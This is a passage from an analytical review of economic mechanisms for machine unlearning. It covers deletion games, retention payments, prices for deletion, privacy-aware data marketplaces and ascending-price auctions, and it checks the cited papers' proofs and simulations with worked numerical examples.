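The noise-adding game earlier had a potential, so users who took turns choosing their best response always reached the equilibrium. Here they may not. Suppose Dan now has no unlearning cost, an independence index of zero and a privacy cost of 1/15, while Eva is as before. All their data is in the model at first. Dan cuts his to 5 units because he wants a total of only 15. His deletion raises Eva's unlearning cost, so she deletes all her data. Dan then wants all 10 of his units back in, which removes Eva's reason to leave, so she puts hers back too, which returns them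 to the start. Dan treats their data as substitutes, while Eva treats it as complements. An equilibrium exists, with 8.5 units from Dan and 6.5 from Eva, but they never reach it by taking turns.

Ding and colleagues show a similar cycle through four points in their own two-user example. They prove that at least one equilibrium always exists. To find one, they instead calculate, for any set of choices, how much each user could gain by switching to her best response, and add up the gains. The sum is zero only at an equilibrium, so a standard optimization program can search for choices that make it zero.

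### What the game assumes

Ding and colleagues calculate these numbers from a logarithmic performance curve taken from earlier work and randomly generated user characteristics, not from observations of people deleting data. The pricing scheme in the next section uses a measured accuracy-loss curve. In Ding and colleagues' game, users know enough about one another to work out their best responses, and each user deletes a random sample of her data.

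Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that each user ignores the effect of her own deletion on the number of unlearning rounds. This is reasonable for a service with a huge number of users, such as Google's keyboard, the paper's example, but less so for the simulations, which have two and ten users. The second is that unusual data raises the privacy cost and the unlearning work but adds no more to accuracy than ordinary data does. Under this assumption, a hospital that deletes its only records of a rare disease reduces the model's accuracy by the same amount as one that deletes as many routine records.

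### Paying some of the leavers to stay

The game has no payments. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, add them in a model with four stages:

1. The buyer offers a menu of contracts, each with an amount of data and a reward.
2. Users pick a contract or decline, and those who accept train the model.
3. Users learn how poorly the model fits their data, which indicates how unusual it is, and decide whether to ask for deletion. Anyone who leaves must return the whole reward.
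4. The buyer pays some of the leavers to stay, and the users who remain unlearn the data of the rest.

Without the refund in stage 3, everyone could collect the reward and then delete.

Users in this game delete either all their data or none of it, and they don't care about the trained model's accuracy. They therefore have no reason to make up for other people's deletions, and only the unlearning cost connects their choices. This makes the game supermodular, meaning that all choices are complements. An equilibrium can be found by starting with everyone in, removing each user who would lose by staying, recalculating the unlearning costs and repeating until nobody else wants to leave. Each exit makes staying less attractive, so users who have left don't want to come back.

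Suppose three users' rewards minus their privacy costs are −1, 2 and 4, and each exit costs everyone who stays 3 in unlearning work. The first user leaves. The second then faces a loss of 1 and leaves, after which the third faces a loss of 2 and leaves as well. If users instead expect the buyer to win back half of those who ask to leave, each deletion request adds only 1.5 to the expected cost, and the second and third users stay. Retention payments can therefore stop a cascade of exits even among users who never receive a payment to stay.

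The payment makes a user who wants to leave indifferent between leaving and staying. It equals her privacy cost plus her share of the unlearning work, minus the reward she keeps by staying. Retaining one user makes it cheaper to retain another, because there is less to unlearn. Suppose Fay and Gus want to leave, each with a reward of 5, and their privacy costs are 6 and 8. If only Gus left, Fay's share of the unlearning work would be 3, and if only Fay left, Gus's share would be 2. Retaining only Fay therefore requires a payment of 4, and retaining only Gus requires 5. Retaining both requires 1 for Fay and 3 for Gus, a total of 4, although the buyer also forgoes both refunds.

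The buyer tries to keep only some users, preferring those who add a lot to accuracy and have low costs. Users with unusual data can also be worth keeping because their exit would create so much work. When choosing whom to keep, the buyer counts the unlearning costs of the people it pays but not those of users who never asked to leave, so part of the harm from each exit is still unpriced.

Precise payments also prevent bluffing. A user who threatens to leave just to get a retention payment gains nothing, because the payment leaves her no better off than if she left. This depends on the buyer knowing her costs. Ding, Sun and colleagues assume that her choice of contract reveals them, but if the buyer overestimated them, she could profit by falsely asking to leave. Han and colleagues object that, under privacy law, a buyer cannot know every user's preferences. They propose raising prices until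 enough users accept, which a later section describes.

In simulations with up to 50,000 users, the scheme lowered the buyer's cost by up to 11.59% compared with paying no one to stay. The paper's headline figure of 53.91% compares the scheme with a buyer who also makes retention payments but sets the original contracts without anticipating deletion. Planning ahead therefore mattered more than the retention payments. The savings came at the users' expense. The 2025 journal version adds a test in which 100 simulated users trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy generally fell least under the proposed scheme and most when the buyer retained nobody. Like the earlier simulations, this test used assumed costs to determine users' decisions.

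### Whether users gain from a right to delete

Ding, Sun and colleagues also compare their scheme with one in which users cannot delete their data after training. Users often do better under the rule that gives them higher costs. If unlearning is expensive, they tend to gain from a right to delete, while the buyer loses. If a ban on deletion makes them much more worried about privacy, they tend to gain from the ban.

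This is because the buyer doesn't know each user's costs when it writes the contracts. To attract users with high costs, it must offer generous terms, which users with lower costs can also take. So it must pay low-cost users more than their costs to get them to choose the contracts meant for them. These surpluses depend on the gaps between users' costs. If all costs double, the gaps double too, but the buyer asks each user for about 29% less data, so the surpluses rise by about 41%.

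This doesn't mean that privacy worries are good for people, because the model assumes that everyone takes part and that the buyer will pay whatever this requires. A buyer with a fixed budget might recruit fewer users.

The buyer could also charge people for withdrawing their data. In *Upcycling Noise for Federated Unlearning* (2024), the server imposes a penalty that rises with how thoroughly a user wants her data forgotten. *A Truthful Incentive Scheme Based on Data Forgetting Game for Federated Unlearning* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2025) considers partial deletion and pays users to leave more data in, with a zero-payment rule to discourage selfish behaviour. The paper reports more accurate models in simulations.

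### When the people who stay resemble the people who left

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, criticize both earlier models for overlooking differences between users' data. If a few users with similar data leave, the model may get much worse for others like them, even if the total amount of data hardly changes. Those users then have less reason to stay, and their exits could harm the next group. Exits can therefore cascade because of lost accuracy as well as unlearning costs.

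In the experiments, three of ten users left, and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell for the worst-affected of the seven who remained. The tasks were classifying news articles and classifying images. The researchers compared full retraining with two schemes that pay the remaining users to take part in unlearning, one with the same price for everyone and one with prices tailored to each user's data.

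| Task | Differences between users' data | Full retraining | Same price for all | Tailored prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Large | −7.5 points | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| News | Medium | −11.1 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| News | Small | −8.5 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Images | Large | −9.6 | −4.1 | −3.0 |
| Images | Medium | −8.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| Images | Small | −5.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the payments themselves, and tailoring them adds between 0.3 and 1.8 points. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, only four of the seven remaining users took part. Two users each held 0.19% of the data, but only the one whose data differed more from the deleted data joined, because she had more to gain from pulling the new model towards her own data.

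These results do not show that a cascade would follow, because nobody in the experiments could leave in response to a worse model. It is also unclear how much the deleted data still influences the new models. The buyer wants both to remove the deleted data and to stay close to the original model, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these aims can conflict. They test unlearning by measuring accuracy on the remaining users' data, which doesn't directly measure the deleted data's remaining influence.

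*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that frequent, large deletions may damage a model irreversibly. The timing of requests may also matter. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) study users who adapt their requests over time and groups who coordinate them, rather than assuming that people delete independently and all at once. They prove that such users can potentially affect a model in ways that others cannot. In experiments on image models, they designed deletion requests using methods for estimating the value of individual records, and these requests changed the models' behaviour significantly.

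## Fixed prices: charging for deletion and paying for participation

The retention payments in Ding, Sun and colleagues' scheme vary by user. A posted price is simpler because the buyer announces one price per record and users choose how to respond. *The Price of Forgetting* (Cui and Cheung, 2024) uses a posted price but reverses the direction of payment. Users pay the buyer for each record they delete, which compensates the buyer for a less accurate model and the work of retraining.

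### What deletion costs the buyer

Cui and Cheung measured both costs before setting a price. They trained small neural networks on three standard datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Adult Income (census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year). They then deleted from 0% to 100% of the data in steps of ten percentage points, retrained each time, and recorded the retraining time and the new model's accuracy on separate test data.

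They compared two ways of retraining. Full retraining starts from scratch without the deleted data. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the results, so only the models whose shards held deleted records need retraining.

With both methods, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster and faster. If s is the amount of data deleted, Cui and Cheung fit the loss of accuracy with an exponential curve:

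A(s) = A₁e^(A₂s) − A₃

They plot the fitted curves but don't print the constants. As an illustration, suppose deleting a fraction f of the data lowers accuracy by 89^f − 1 percentage points. Deleting the first tenth then lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, deleting half lowers it by 8.4, and deleting the final tenth alone lowers it by 32.

Retraining time fits a straight line, T(s) = T₀(D − s), where D is the original amount of data and s is the amount deleted. The time falls as s grows because less data remains to train on. If nobody deletes anything, the time is zero because no retraining is needed. The first deletion in a batch therefore triggers the retraining, and each further deletion makes it slightly quicker.

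SISA is much faster than full retraining but has the same pattern. The time axis on the paper's SISA chart goes up to 20 seconds, compared with 200 for full retraining. Scattered deletions affect almost every shard. With 20 shards, deleting 60 random images from MNIST would leave about one shard untouched.

The measurements come from real models, but the networks have only a few layers and retrain in minutes, and the deleted records are a random sample. The curve could look quite different for a large language model, or if the people who delete have unusual data.

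### The user's rule and the buyer's price

A user with d records who deletes x of them gets a privacy benefit of λ ln(x + 1), where λ is the value she places on privacy, and pays b for each deletion. One more deletion is worth λ/(x + 1) to her, so she continues until this equals the price:

x = λ/b − 1, but never less than 0 or more than d

If λ is 12 and she has 10 records, she deletes 3 of them at a price of 3. At a price of 12 or more she deletes nothing, and at 1.09 or less she deletes everything.

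This rule doesn't depend on other users. Users don't care about the model's accuracy and do none of the retraining, so one person's deletion doesn't affect whether anyone else stays or leaves, and the buyer bears the whole accuracy loss.

A user who deletes only part of her data pays b × x = λ − b in total, so raising the price b by 1 reduces the buyer's revenue from her by 1. The same increase brings in 10 more from a user who deletes all 10 of her records. The buyer weighs these changes in revenue against the damage that deletions do to its model.

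Profit can have more than one peak as the price changes, even when the accuracy lost to the first deletion outweighs the retraining time it saves. Cui and Cheung state that profit is a concave function of price under this condition, and so has a single peak, and their algorithm for finding the best price relies on this. Suppose unlearning costs almost nothing, and 21 users have 10 records each. Twenty of them have a λ of 5.5 and one has a λ of 110. Profit is about 105 at a price of 0.5, falls to 55 at a price of 5.5, and rises to 100 at a price of 10. An algorithm that only moves toward higher profit could stop at the wrong peak.

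### Who gains from a price on deletion

Cui and Cheung simulated 6,000 users with 10 MNIST images each and values of λ spread evenly between 0.5 and 30. The buyer valued a percentage point of accuracy at 3,000 and a second of retraining at 1. At those rates, 20 seconds of retraining counts for less than a hundredth of a point of accuracy, so the time curve has almost no effect on the results.

They compared their price with free deletion and with a ban on deletion, and varied the share of users who were informed, meaning that they considered deleting at all. Only the price made the buyer a profit, and it also produced the largest total benefit. Free deletion caused the buyer heavy losses, and the total benefit fell once more than about 30% of users were informed.

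The comparison leaves out two alternatives that matter for policy. One is to charge users a price equal to the damage each deletion causes, and the other is to pay them for each record they leave in. Charging for the damage gives the largest possible total, but a buyer that wants to maximize profit will charge more, like any monopolist. The table shows all five cases for the simulated users, assuming that everyone is informed and that accuracy follows the illustrative curve above.

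| Rule | Price per record | Data deleted | Buyer's payoff | Users' payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free deletion | 0 | 100% | −264,000 | 219,500 | −44,500 |
| No deletion | – | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users pay, at the buyer's best price | 3.84 | 30% | 61,000 | 73,500 | 134,500 |
| Users pay, at the price with the largest total | 2.40 | 53% | 47,000 | 108,000 | 155,000 |
| Buyer pays, at the buyer's best price | 1.92 | 63% | −90,000 | 240,000 | 150,000 |

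Cui and Cheung conclude that their mechanism improves the buyer's profit without reducing social welfare. This is true of total welfare, but users who could delete their data for free would lose two-thirds of their payoff if they had to pay to delete it. Paying users to leave their data in makes both them and the buyer better off than free deletion does.

At any given price, users delete the same amount whether the buyer charges them for deletion or pays them to keep their data in, because giving up a payment of 2 costs a user as much as paying a charge of 2. But the buyer picks a different price in each case. It sets the charge too high because it collects the money, and sets the payment too low because it has to pay it. A buyer that pays for retention may also pay uninformed users for records they would not have deleted anyway.

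### What the law allows

Article 12(5) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to act on erasure requests free of charge. If a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because someone keeps repeating it, the company can refuse it or charge a reasonable fee that reflects its administrative costs. Those costs do not include lost accuracy. Cui and Cheung treat the regulation as setting a price of zero and call it unfair to the buyer. Their mechanism would therefore need a change in the law wherever the right to erasure applies.

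Paying people to leave their data in faces fewer obstacles, but a company can't buy a permanent commitment. When it relies on consent, the GDPR lets people withdraw that consent at any time. A recital adds that consent isn't freely given if a person can't withdraw it without detriment. Ding, Sun and colleagues' contracts might not meet this standard, because anyone who leaves must return the whole reward.

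The California Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit. It allows businesses to offer financial incentives, including payments, for collecting, selling or retaining personal information. People must opt in and can withdraw at any time, and the incentive can't be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. The state's regulations also require the business to give a good-faith estimate of what the data is worth to it. A measured accuracy curve would help with that estimate, though a record's value depends on how many other people have already deleted their data. On the illustrative curve, a record is worth about ten times as much to the buyer when half the data is gone as when none is.

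### When users also want an accurate model

Cui and Cheung published a longer journal version of the paper in 2025. According to Han and colleagues, in its user model the buyer pays users for the data they leave in, the price can differ for each user, and users lose when the shared model gets worse. Cui also describes a mechanism that compensates users for data they don't delete. It has a single Nash equilibrium, which users reach by repeatedly choosing their best responses.

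User i now gets her privacy benefit, plus a payment of b_i for each record she leaves in, minus θ_i A(s), where θ_i is how much she minds a loss of accuracy. With the same logarithmic privacy benefit as before, her rule becomes

x_i = λ_i/(b_i + θ_i A′(s)) − 1

Here A′(s) is the accuracy lost when somebody deletes one more record. A user who cares about accuracy therefore acts as if she were paid extra for staying. Suppose λ_i is 12 and the buyer pays 2 per record. A user who doesn't care about accuracy deletes 5 records. If she valued the accuracy lost from one more deletion at 1, she would delete only 3.

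This creates the strategic link that the 2024 version lacks. The slope of the accuracy curve, A′(s), rises as people delete more. If other people's deletions double this slope, the user in the example deletes 2 records instead of 3. Deletions are strategic substitutes, as they are for Ben and Cleo when unlearning is free.

The game has a single equilibrium because it has a weighted version of the noise-adding game's potential. When every θ_i is above zero, this weighted potential is the sum of all users' privacy benefits and payments, each divided by that user's θ_i, minus A(s), and it has only one peak. The cycles in Ding and colleagues' game don't arise here because the buyer does all the retraining.

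Personal prices let the buyer pay less to people who would leave most of their data in anyway. To keep the user in the example at 3 deletions, the buyer has to pay her 2 per record. It would have to pay 3 to someone with the same λ who didn't care about accuracy, and 5 if that person's λ were 20. Setting these prices requires knowing every user's λ_i and θ_i, and a third number for how quickly the value of further deletions falls. Uniform ascending prices, which the next section covers, don't require this information.

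Even a buyer with all this information has no reason to pay for the benefit users give one another, so it can set prices too low for the group, as in the earlier 100-user example.

### When joining is worth more if others join

A company can also give people a service, instead of money, in exchange for their data. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (Sen, Wang and Ziani, 2024) models a platform that collects its members' data this way and resells it to other firms at a fixed price per record. The service may improve as more people join, for instance because the platform can make better recommendations with more data.

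Here a person who withholds her data loses the service as well. That removes the free-riding in the earlier examples.

The resale price affects members' privacy. Each data buyer has a fixed budget and picks members' records at random. At a higher price it can afford fewer records, so each member's data reaches fewer firms. A member's privacy cost is v, her concern for privacy, times the number of firms she expects to obtain her data. Members' values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

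Suppose there are 1,000 potential members and four firms that buy data, each with a budget of 5,000. Suppose first that the service is worth 2 to each member, however many people join. At a price of 9 per record, each firm can afford 556 records, so when 500 people join, all four firms buy every member's data. A person with v above 0.5 stays out because her privacy cost would exceed 2. Above a price of 10, everyone joins.

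The jump from 500 members to 1,000 happens even though the service is the same however many people join. Firms with fixed budgets buy a smaller share of the members' data when the platform has more members, so each person who joins makes joining safer for the rest. Sen and colleagues show that if privacy costs didn't depend on how widely the platform sold the data, the resale price would have no effect on membership.

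The change can also be gradual if one firm has most of the money. With two firms whose budgets are 1,000 and 9,000, and a service worth 1.5, membership rises smoothly from 75% at a price of 1.33 to 100% at a price of 2. If the service is worth at least as much as the number of firms, everyone joins at any price, because even the most private person would accept having every firm buy her data.

### How a small price cut can empty the platform

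Now suppose the service improves as more people join, so that its value is 2 times the share who join. If everyone has joined and the price is 10, each of the original four firms can buy half the members' records, so a member's data reaches two firms on average. The person who values privacy most gains 2 from the service and loses 2 in privacy, so she is just willing to stay.

At a price of 9, a member's data would reach 2.22 firms on average, so the 100 members who value privacy most leave. The service is then worth only 1.8, and the firms' purchases are spread over fewer people, so more members leave. If everybody reconsiders after each round, membership falls from 1,000 to 900, 729, 478 and 239, and then keeps halving. The firms end up with no data, although the price cut should have given them more.

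Sen and colleagues prove that a threshold price of this kind exists whenever the service at full membership is worth less than the number of firms. Below the threshold, no equilibrium has any members. At or above it, full membership is an equilibrium. Strictly above it, an equilibrium with partial membership can also exist. The share who join in that equilibrium falls as the price rises, which looks odd because a higher price protects members better.

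Their conditions for the partial equilibrium can be simplified. It exists whenever the price is above the threshold, and the share of users who join is the threshold price divided by the actual price. This share is a critical mass. If more users than this join, others follow until everyone is in, and if fewer join, people leave until nobody is. A higher price lowers the critical mass because it makes joining safer for the first members.

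| Resale price | Records each firm can afford | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 556 | None is large enough |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 455 | 909 |
| 20 | 250 | 500 |
| 40 | 125 | 250 |

At a price of 11, a platform with 950 members therefore fills up, while one with 900 empties. A new platform could start with a high price, so that few firms get each member's data, and lower it once people have joined. Raising the price back above the threshold after a collapse wouldn't bring members back by itself, because an empty platform is also an equilibrium.

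The platform gains little from pricing close to the threshold. At full membership, the four firms spend their whole budgets at any price from 10 upwards, so the platform earns 20,000 whether it charges 10 or 20. But at 20 the firms get half as many records, which makes their own models worse.

The threshold can also change while the price stays fixed. If a fifth firm with the same budget enters, the threshold rises from 10 to 12.5, and a platform that charges 11 loses everyone. For members, more demand for data at a fixed price means less privacy.

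### Whether everyone really leaves

Complete collapse depends on assuming that the service's value rises in proportion to membership. That is plausible for a social network but less so for a shared model, where later records add less than early ones. Sen and colleagues also simulate diminishing returns. If the service in the example were worth 2 times the share of members raised to the power 0.7, the decline at a price of 9 would stop at about 99 members, because a small platform would still be useful to people who care little about privacy.

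Their other simulations draw on a survey in which 10.7% of people reported low concern for privacy, 35.5% medium and 53.7% high. They give the first group a privacy cost of zero, so some people stay at any price. The simulations appear to swap the other two shares, which makes the simulated people less concerned about privacy than the survey found. With the paper's numbers and a boundary of 0.7 between medium and high concern, membership in the example would settle at about 174. A small price cut still causes a very large drop in membership, but the people who remain care least about privacy, and the platform's data then mostly describes them.

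Sen and colleagues also assume that nobody can join and then opt out of data collection. California gives people the right to opt out of the sale of their data. If members could do this and keep the same service, every member who cared about privacy would gain by opting out. The platform would keep those members but lose the right to sell their records, and the resale price would no longer affect who joins.

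## Rising prices paid to users who leave their data in

To set a personal price for each user, a buyer has to know how much each one values privacy and accuracy. Han, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Buyer-Initiated Auction Mechanism for Data Redemption in Machine Unlearning*, propose an auction that doesn't require this knowledge. The buyer starts with a low price per record and raises it in small steps. Users sell a record by agreeing to leave it in the model for payment, and they can delete whatever they don't sell. Users who care little about privacy sell early, while others wait for a higher price.

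In 2026 the researchers extended the paper to accuracy-aware users and called the procedure an ascending quotation. They compared it with schemes that rely on full information and concluded that the buyer loses almost nothing by lacking that information. The simulations support this conclusion for a buyer that only wants the right amount of data for itself. They provide little evidence about the accuracy externality, because accuracy hardly affected the simulated users' payoffs.

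### How the quotation works

Each round has four steps:

1. The buyer announces a price per record and privately works out how many more records it wants at that price.
2. Each user offers the number of records she would sell.
3. The buyer accepts all the offers or, if they add up to more than it wants, only as many records as it wants.
4. If the buyer still wants data, it raises the price and starts again.

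Users know the current price and their own past sales, but not the buyer's demand or one another's offers.

Suppose Hal and Ivy each have 10 records in a model. The benefit of deleting x records is again λ ln(x + 1), with λ = 12 for Hal and 24 for Ivy. The buyer values the first record it keeps at 15, the second at 14, the third at 13 and so on.

| Price | Hal offers | Ivy offers | Buyer wants | Buyer buys | Total kept |
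|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The buyer pays 33 for the 12 records. At a single price of 4, it would have paid 48.

In the last round, Hal and Ivy offer three records and the buyer wants two. The buyer can accept the largest offers first, the smallest first, a proportional share of each, or offers in random order. In simulations by Han and colleagues, accepting the smallest offers first gave the largest total benefit, but the four rules differed by less than 2%, because offers can exceed demand only in the last round.

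The buyer doesn't have to retrain the model if nobody deletes anything, so the procedure ends with an attempt to buy all the remaining data. The buyer keeps announcing higher prices but buys only if every user agrees to sell everything she has left. This cannot succeed in the paper's simulations, because a typical user would want about 10 for her last record and the buyer gives up before the price reaches 0.01.

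### Who gains when only the buyer cares about accuracy

Suppose the price rises in tiny steps and users sell each record as soon as the price covers its privacy cost. The price stops rising when the next record's privacy cost to its owner equals what the record would save the buyer. If only the buyer cares about accuracy, this outcome is also the social optimum, setting aside the option of avoiding retraining altogether. The buyer can reach it without knowing any user's λ.

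The buyer also takes nearly all the gain. If Hal sells his eighth record at 4, he receives 20 in total and loses 15.6 in privacy by leaving the eight records in. He is 4.4 better off than if he had deleted everything for free. At a single price of 4, he would have been 16.4 better off. With smaller price steps, his gain from the quotation would shrink toward zero. Han and colleagues also found in simulations that, compared with a single price, the quotation helped the buyer more than it hurt users.

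Users therefore have a reason to wait for a better price. Han and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know when the quotation will end should sell as soon as she can profit. In the 2026 extension, they accept that some users might gain by waiting, but argue that the gain vanishes as the price steps get smaller. The gain from waiting one more round does vanish, but smaller steps also mean more rounds.

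For example, suppose a user values the privacy of her only record at 2 and thinks the quotation is equally likely to end at any price up to 10. Selling at 2 gains her nothing. Once the price reaches 2, she sees an even chance that it will reach 6, so waiting for 6 gains her 2 on average, however small the steps are. The researchers justify immediate selling with the belief that a quotation that has already lasted a long time will probably continue, but that belief makes waiting more attractive. If many users wait, the buyer pays more and keeps less data.

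### What an accuracy-aware seller does

An accuracy-aware user has the same payoff as in the previous section, except that the buyer offers everyone one price, B. If she leaves in y_i of her d_i records, she gets

W_i = P_i(d_i − y_i) + B y_i − θ_i A(s)

P_i is her privacy benefit from the records she deletes, and θ_i A(s) is again her loss from a less accurate model when users delete s records in total. In the extension, P_i can be logarithmic, as in the examples so far, or closer to a straight line.

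The last user to sell can take everyone else's sales as given. If she sells one more record, she loses P_i′ in privacy, earns B and gets a more accurate model, which is worth θ_i A′(s) to her. She stops selling when

P_i′(d_i − y_i) = B + θ_i A′(s)

The marginal value of her privacy then equals the price plus her own marginal benefit from accuracy. With logarithmic privacy, this marginal value is λ_i/(d_i − y_i + 1).

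The general condition in the extension is correct, but the version for logarithmic privacy has the accuracy term on the wrong side. This reverses the term's sign, so a more accurate model counts as a harm to the user. The user from the previous section has 10 records, a λ of 12, a price of 2 and an accuracy benefit of 1 per record. Under the correct condition she deletes 3 records, but with the sign reversed she would delete all 10.

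### Gaps in the proofs

The researchers use two theorems to describe what users would do if they could see all earlier sales and predict later ones. According to one theorem, each user sells in a single round. To prove it, the researchers take a user who sells in two rounds, hold everyone else's sales fixed and move her earlier sale to the later round. She sells the same amount at a higher price, so selling in two rounds cannot be her best choice.

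By the same reasoning, everyone would wait until the last round to sell, because they would earn more then than in any earlier round. But the next step of the analysis assumes that no two users sell in the same round.

In practice, users sell early because others might fill the buyer's demand first, a risk the proof leaves out. Suppose a user has two records, and selling them would cause privacy losses she values at 1 and 2.5. The price is 2 now and 3 in the next round, but she has only a one-in-five chance of being able to sell then. Her expected gain is 1.1 if she sells the first record now and offers the second in the next round, compared with 0.5 if she holds both back until then.

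The other theorem states that the game has exactly one equilibrium when users sell in turn. Its proof requires every user's payoff to be concave, and therefore single-peaked. This is true for the last seller, but the researchers only assert it for earlier ones, and it can fail. When an early seller leaves in more data, a later seller leaves in less, which cancels some of the gain in accuracy. Once the later seller leaves in none, this cancellation stops and the early seller's benefit from one more record jumps. Her payoff therefore has an upward kink at that point and may have two peaks.

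Suppose Jon chooses how many records to leave in, and then Kay does. Each has 10 records and a θ of 1, and the accuracy loss is s²/2, where s is the number of records missing from the model. After payment, each record left in gives Jon a net privacy loss of 2.2 and Kay one of 12. Kay leaves in records until only 12 are missing, so she leaves in 8 if Jon leaves in none, and one fewer for each record he leaves in. Jon's first 8 records therefore only replace hers, and he loses 17.6 in privacy without improving the model. His last two reduce the number missing from 12 to 10, which gains him 22 in accuracy minus 4.4 in privacy, or 17.6. He is equally well off leaving in all his records or none, so the game has two equilibria.

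Exact ties like this are rare, so most such games will still have one equilibrium. But even without a tie, Jon's choice is very sensitive to his net cost. He leaves in all his data at 2.1 per record and none at 2.3. A program that looks for the nearest peak could easily choose the wrong one. The proof also assumes a fixed order of sales, although users in the model can choose when to sell.

### Comparing three kinds of pricing

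The extension's simulations have ten users with 6,000 records each. Values of λ range evenly from 0.5 to 30, and values of θ from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the results over 5,000 random groups of users. They defined total benefit as the users' payoff from privacy and accuracy, plus the buyer's savings compared with a case where all users delete all their data.

They compared three schemes. In personal pricing, which they took from Cui and Cheung's 2025 article, the buyer knows every user's preferences. In the fully informed quotation, users see one another's sales and plan ahead. In the uninformed quotation, neither the buyer nor the users know anything about other people's preferences.

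| Scheme | Total benefit, main test | Total benefit, "oversupply" test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pricing | 1,968 | 7,581 |
| Fully informed quotation | 1,981 | 7,619 |
| Uninformed quotation | 1,977 | 4,604 |

In the main test, the uninformed quotation achieves more than 99% of the total under either of the other schemes. The researchers treat personal pricing as an upper bound, because a buyer that can set a price for each user can also set the same price for all of them. But the fully informed quotation scores 1,981, above the 1,968 for personal pricing. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in averages over 5,000 groups.

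The argument for the bound leaves out the buyer's incentives. A buyer could copy a price that is good for everyone, but it has no reason to if a lower price costs it less. With personal prices, it pays a user the same amount for each of her records, so raising the price to get one more record means paying more for the rest. The buyer therefore keeps prices down, and users delete too much data. Under the pricing in the quotation, the buyer can pay more for the last records without paying more for the earlier ones.

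The model's formulas confirm this. The table gives the totals when users don't care about accuracy, using average values of λ and tiny price steps for the quotation.

| Rule | Total reported in the extension | Recomputed total | Data deleted, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deletes | 950 | 956 | 0% |
| Everyone deletes everything | 1,329 | 1,327 | 100% |
| Single price that costs the buyer least | 1,520 | 1,957 | 46% |
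| Personal prices that cost the buyer least | 1,976 | 1,958 | 44% |
| Uninformed quotation | 1,988 | 1,991 | 29% |

Most of the figures agree closely, but the reported total for a single price looks too low. It is closer to 1,580, the total when users pay the buyer for deletions, as in Cui and Cheung's 2024 scheme. When the buyer pays users, a single price does almost exactly as well as a separate price for each person. Knowing individual preferences is therefore worth very little in this market, whichever scheme the buyer uses.

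A test with inaccurate information supports the same conclusion. The researchers added random errors to the buyer's estimates of λ and θ. At the highest level, the typical error was five times the true value, enough to make about 42% of the estimates negative. Personal pricing still scored 1,821, only 8% less than the 1,973 it scored without errors. The quotation uses no estimates, so it stayed at 1,981, but its advantage was small even when the buyer's information was nearly worthless.

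### The 61% result

In the "oversupply" test, the buyer values accuracy at 10,000 instead of 1,500, and retraining costs 0.05 per remaining record instead of 0.000285. The uninformed quotation achieves only 61% of the total under personal pricing. The researchers attribute this to users offering more data than the buyer wants and the buyer purchasing it from the wrong people.

That explanation doesn't fit their other results. Only the last round can have too many offers, and in the 2025 simulations the choice of sellers in that round changed the total by less than 2%. The researchers also report that the buyer in this test got about 89% of the data it wanted, so it didn't end up with too much.

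An accounting difference is more likely. With the stated parameters, the largest possible total when users delete some of their data is about 4,620, so the quotation's 4,604 is close to the maximum. The other two schemes, personal pricing and the fully informed quotation, score about 3,000 more. Retraining on all 60,000 records would cost exactly 3,000, and avoiding that cost may have been counted as a gain for those two schemes but not for the quotation. Without the extra 3,000, they score 4,581 and 4,619 respectively, which eliminates the 39% loss.

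The quotation has a weakness in this market. If nobody deleted anything, the buyer would not have to retrain, and the total would be about 6,370. A rising price per record cannot achieve this because users want so much for their last few records. But every user would accept a flat payment of 261 for deleting nothing, because even the most private user values deleting all her data at only 261. The buyer would pay 2,610 in total and still be about 470 better off than with the quotation. To make this offer, it would only need to know the highest λ.

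### How little the users had at stake

In the main test, the buyer loses 1,500 for each unit of accuracy lost. The average user loses 2.5 (the mean θ), so all ten users together lose 25. When about three-quarters of the data stays in the model, one more record improves accuracy by an amount worth 0.0084 to the buyer and 0.000014 to the average user. The price is close to 0.01, so it matters about 600 times as much to the average user's decision as the model's accuracy does.

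The benefit to the other nine users is also small, at about 1.4% of the price. If the buyer and all ten users ignored the users' interest in accuracy, users would delete about 190 too many of the 60,000 records, and the total benefit would fall by about 0.01, from nearly 2,000. The simulations could not have detected a loss that small, so they cannot test how well the quotation handles the accuracy externality.

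The researchers also compared how much data users sold at different values of θ, which measures how much a user cares about accuracy. Users with low, medium and high θ sold 0.75, 0.74 and 0.73 of their data. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that people who care more about accuracy contribute more, with the payment acting as a Pigouvian subsidy that reduces free-riding. But the shares fall as θ rises, while the payoff formula predicts that they should rise by less than 0.001. The reversed sign in the logarithmic condition would make them fall by the same small amount, so it cannot explain a drop of 0.02 either.

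The buyer considers only its own savings when deciding how far to raise the price, so the payment isn't a Pigouvian subsidy for the users' accuracy.

The small stakes also undermine the researchers' argument that the prospect of a worse model would deter users from conspiring to hold back data and push up the price. If all ten users refused to sell until the price reached 0.02, each would gain about 30 on average after her privacy cost and lose only about 0.6 from the less accurate model.

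### A test with more at stake

With more users, the externality would be much larger. The extension's sensitivity tests stop at 50 users, although its main example is a mobile network operator, which may have millions of customers. Han and colleagues based their settings on Cui and Cheung's 2024 simulation but divided the same number of records among ten users instead of 6,000.

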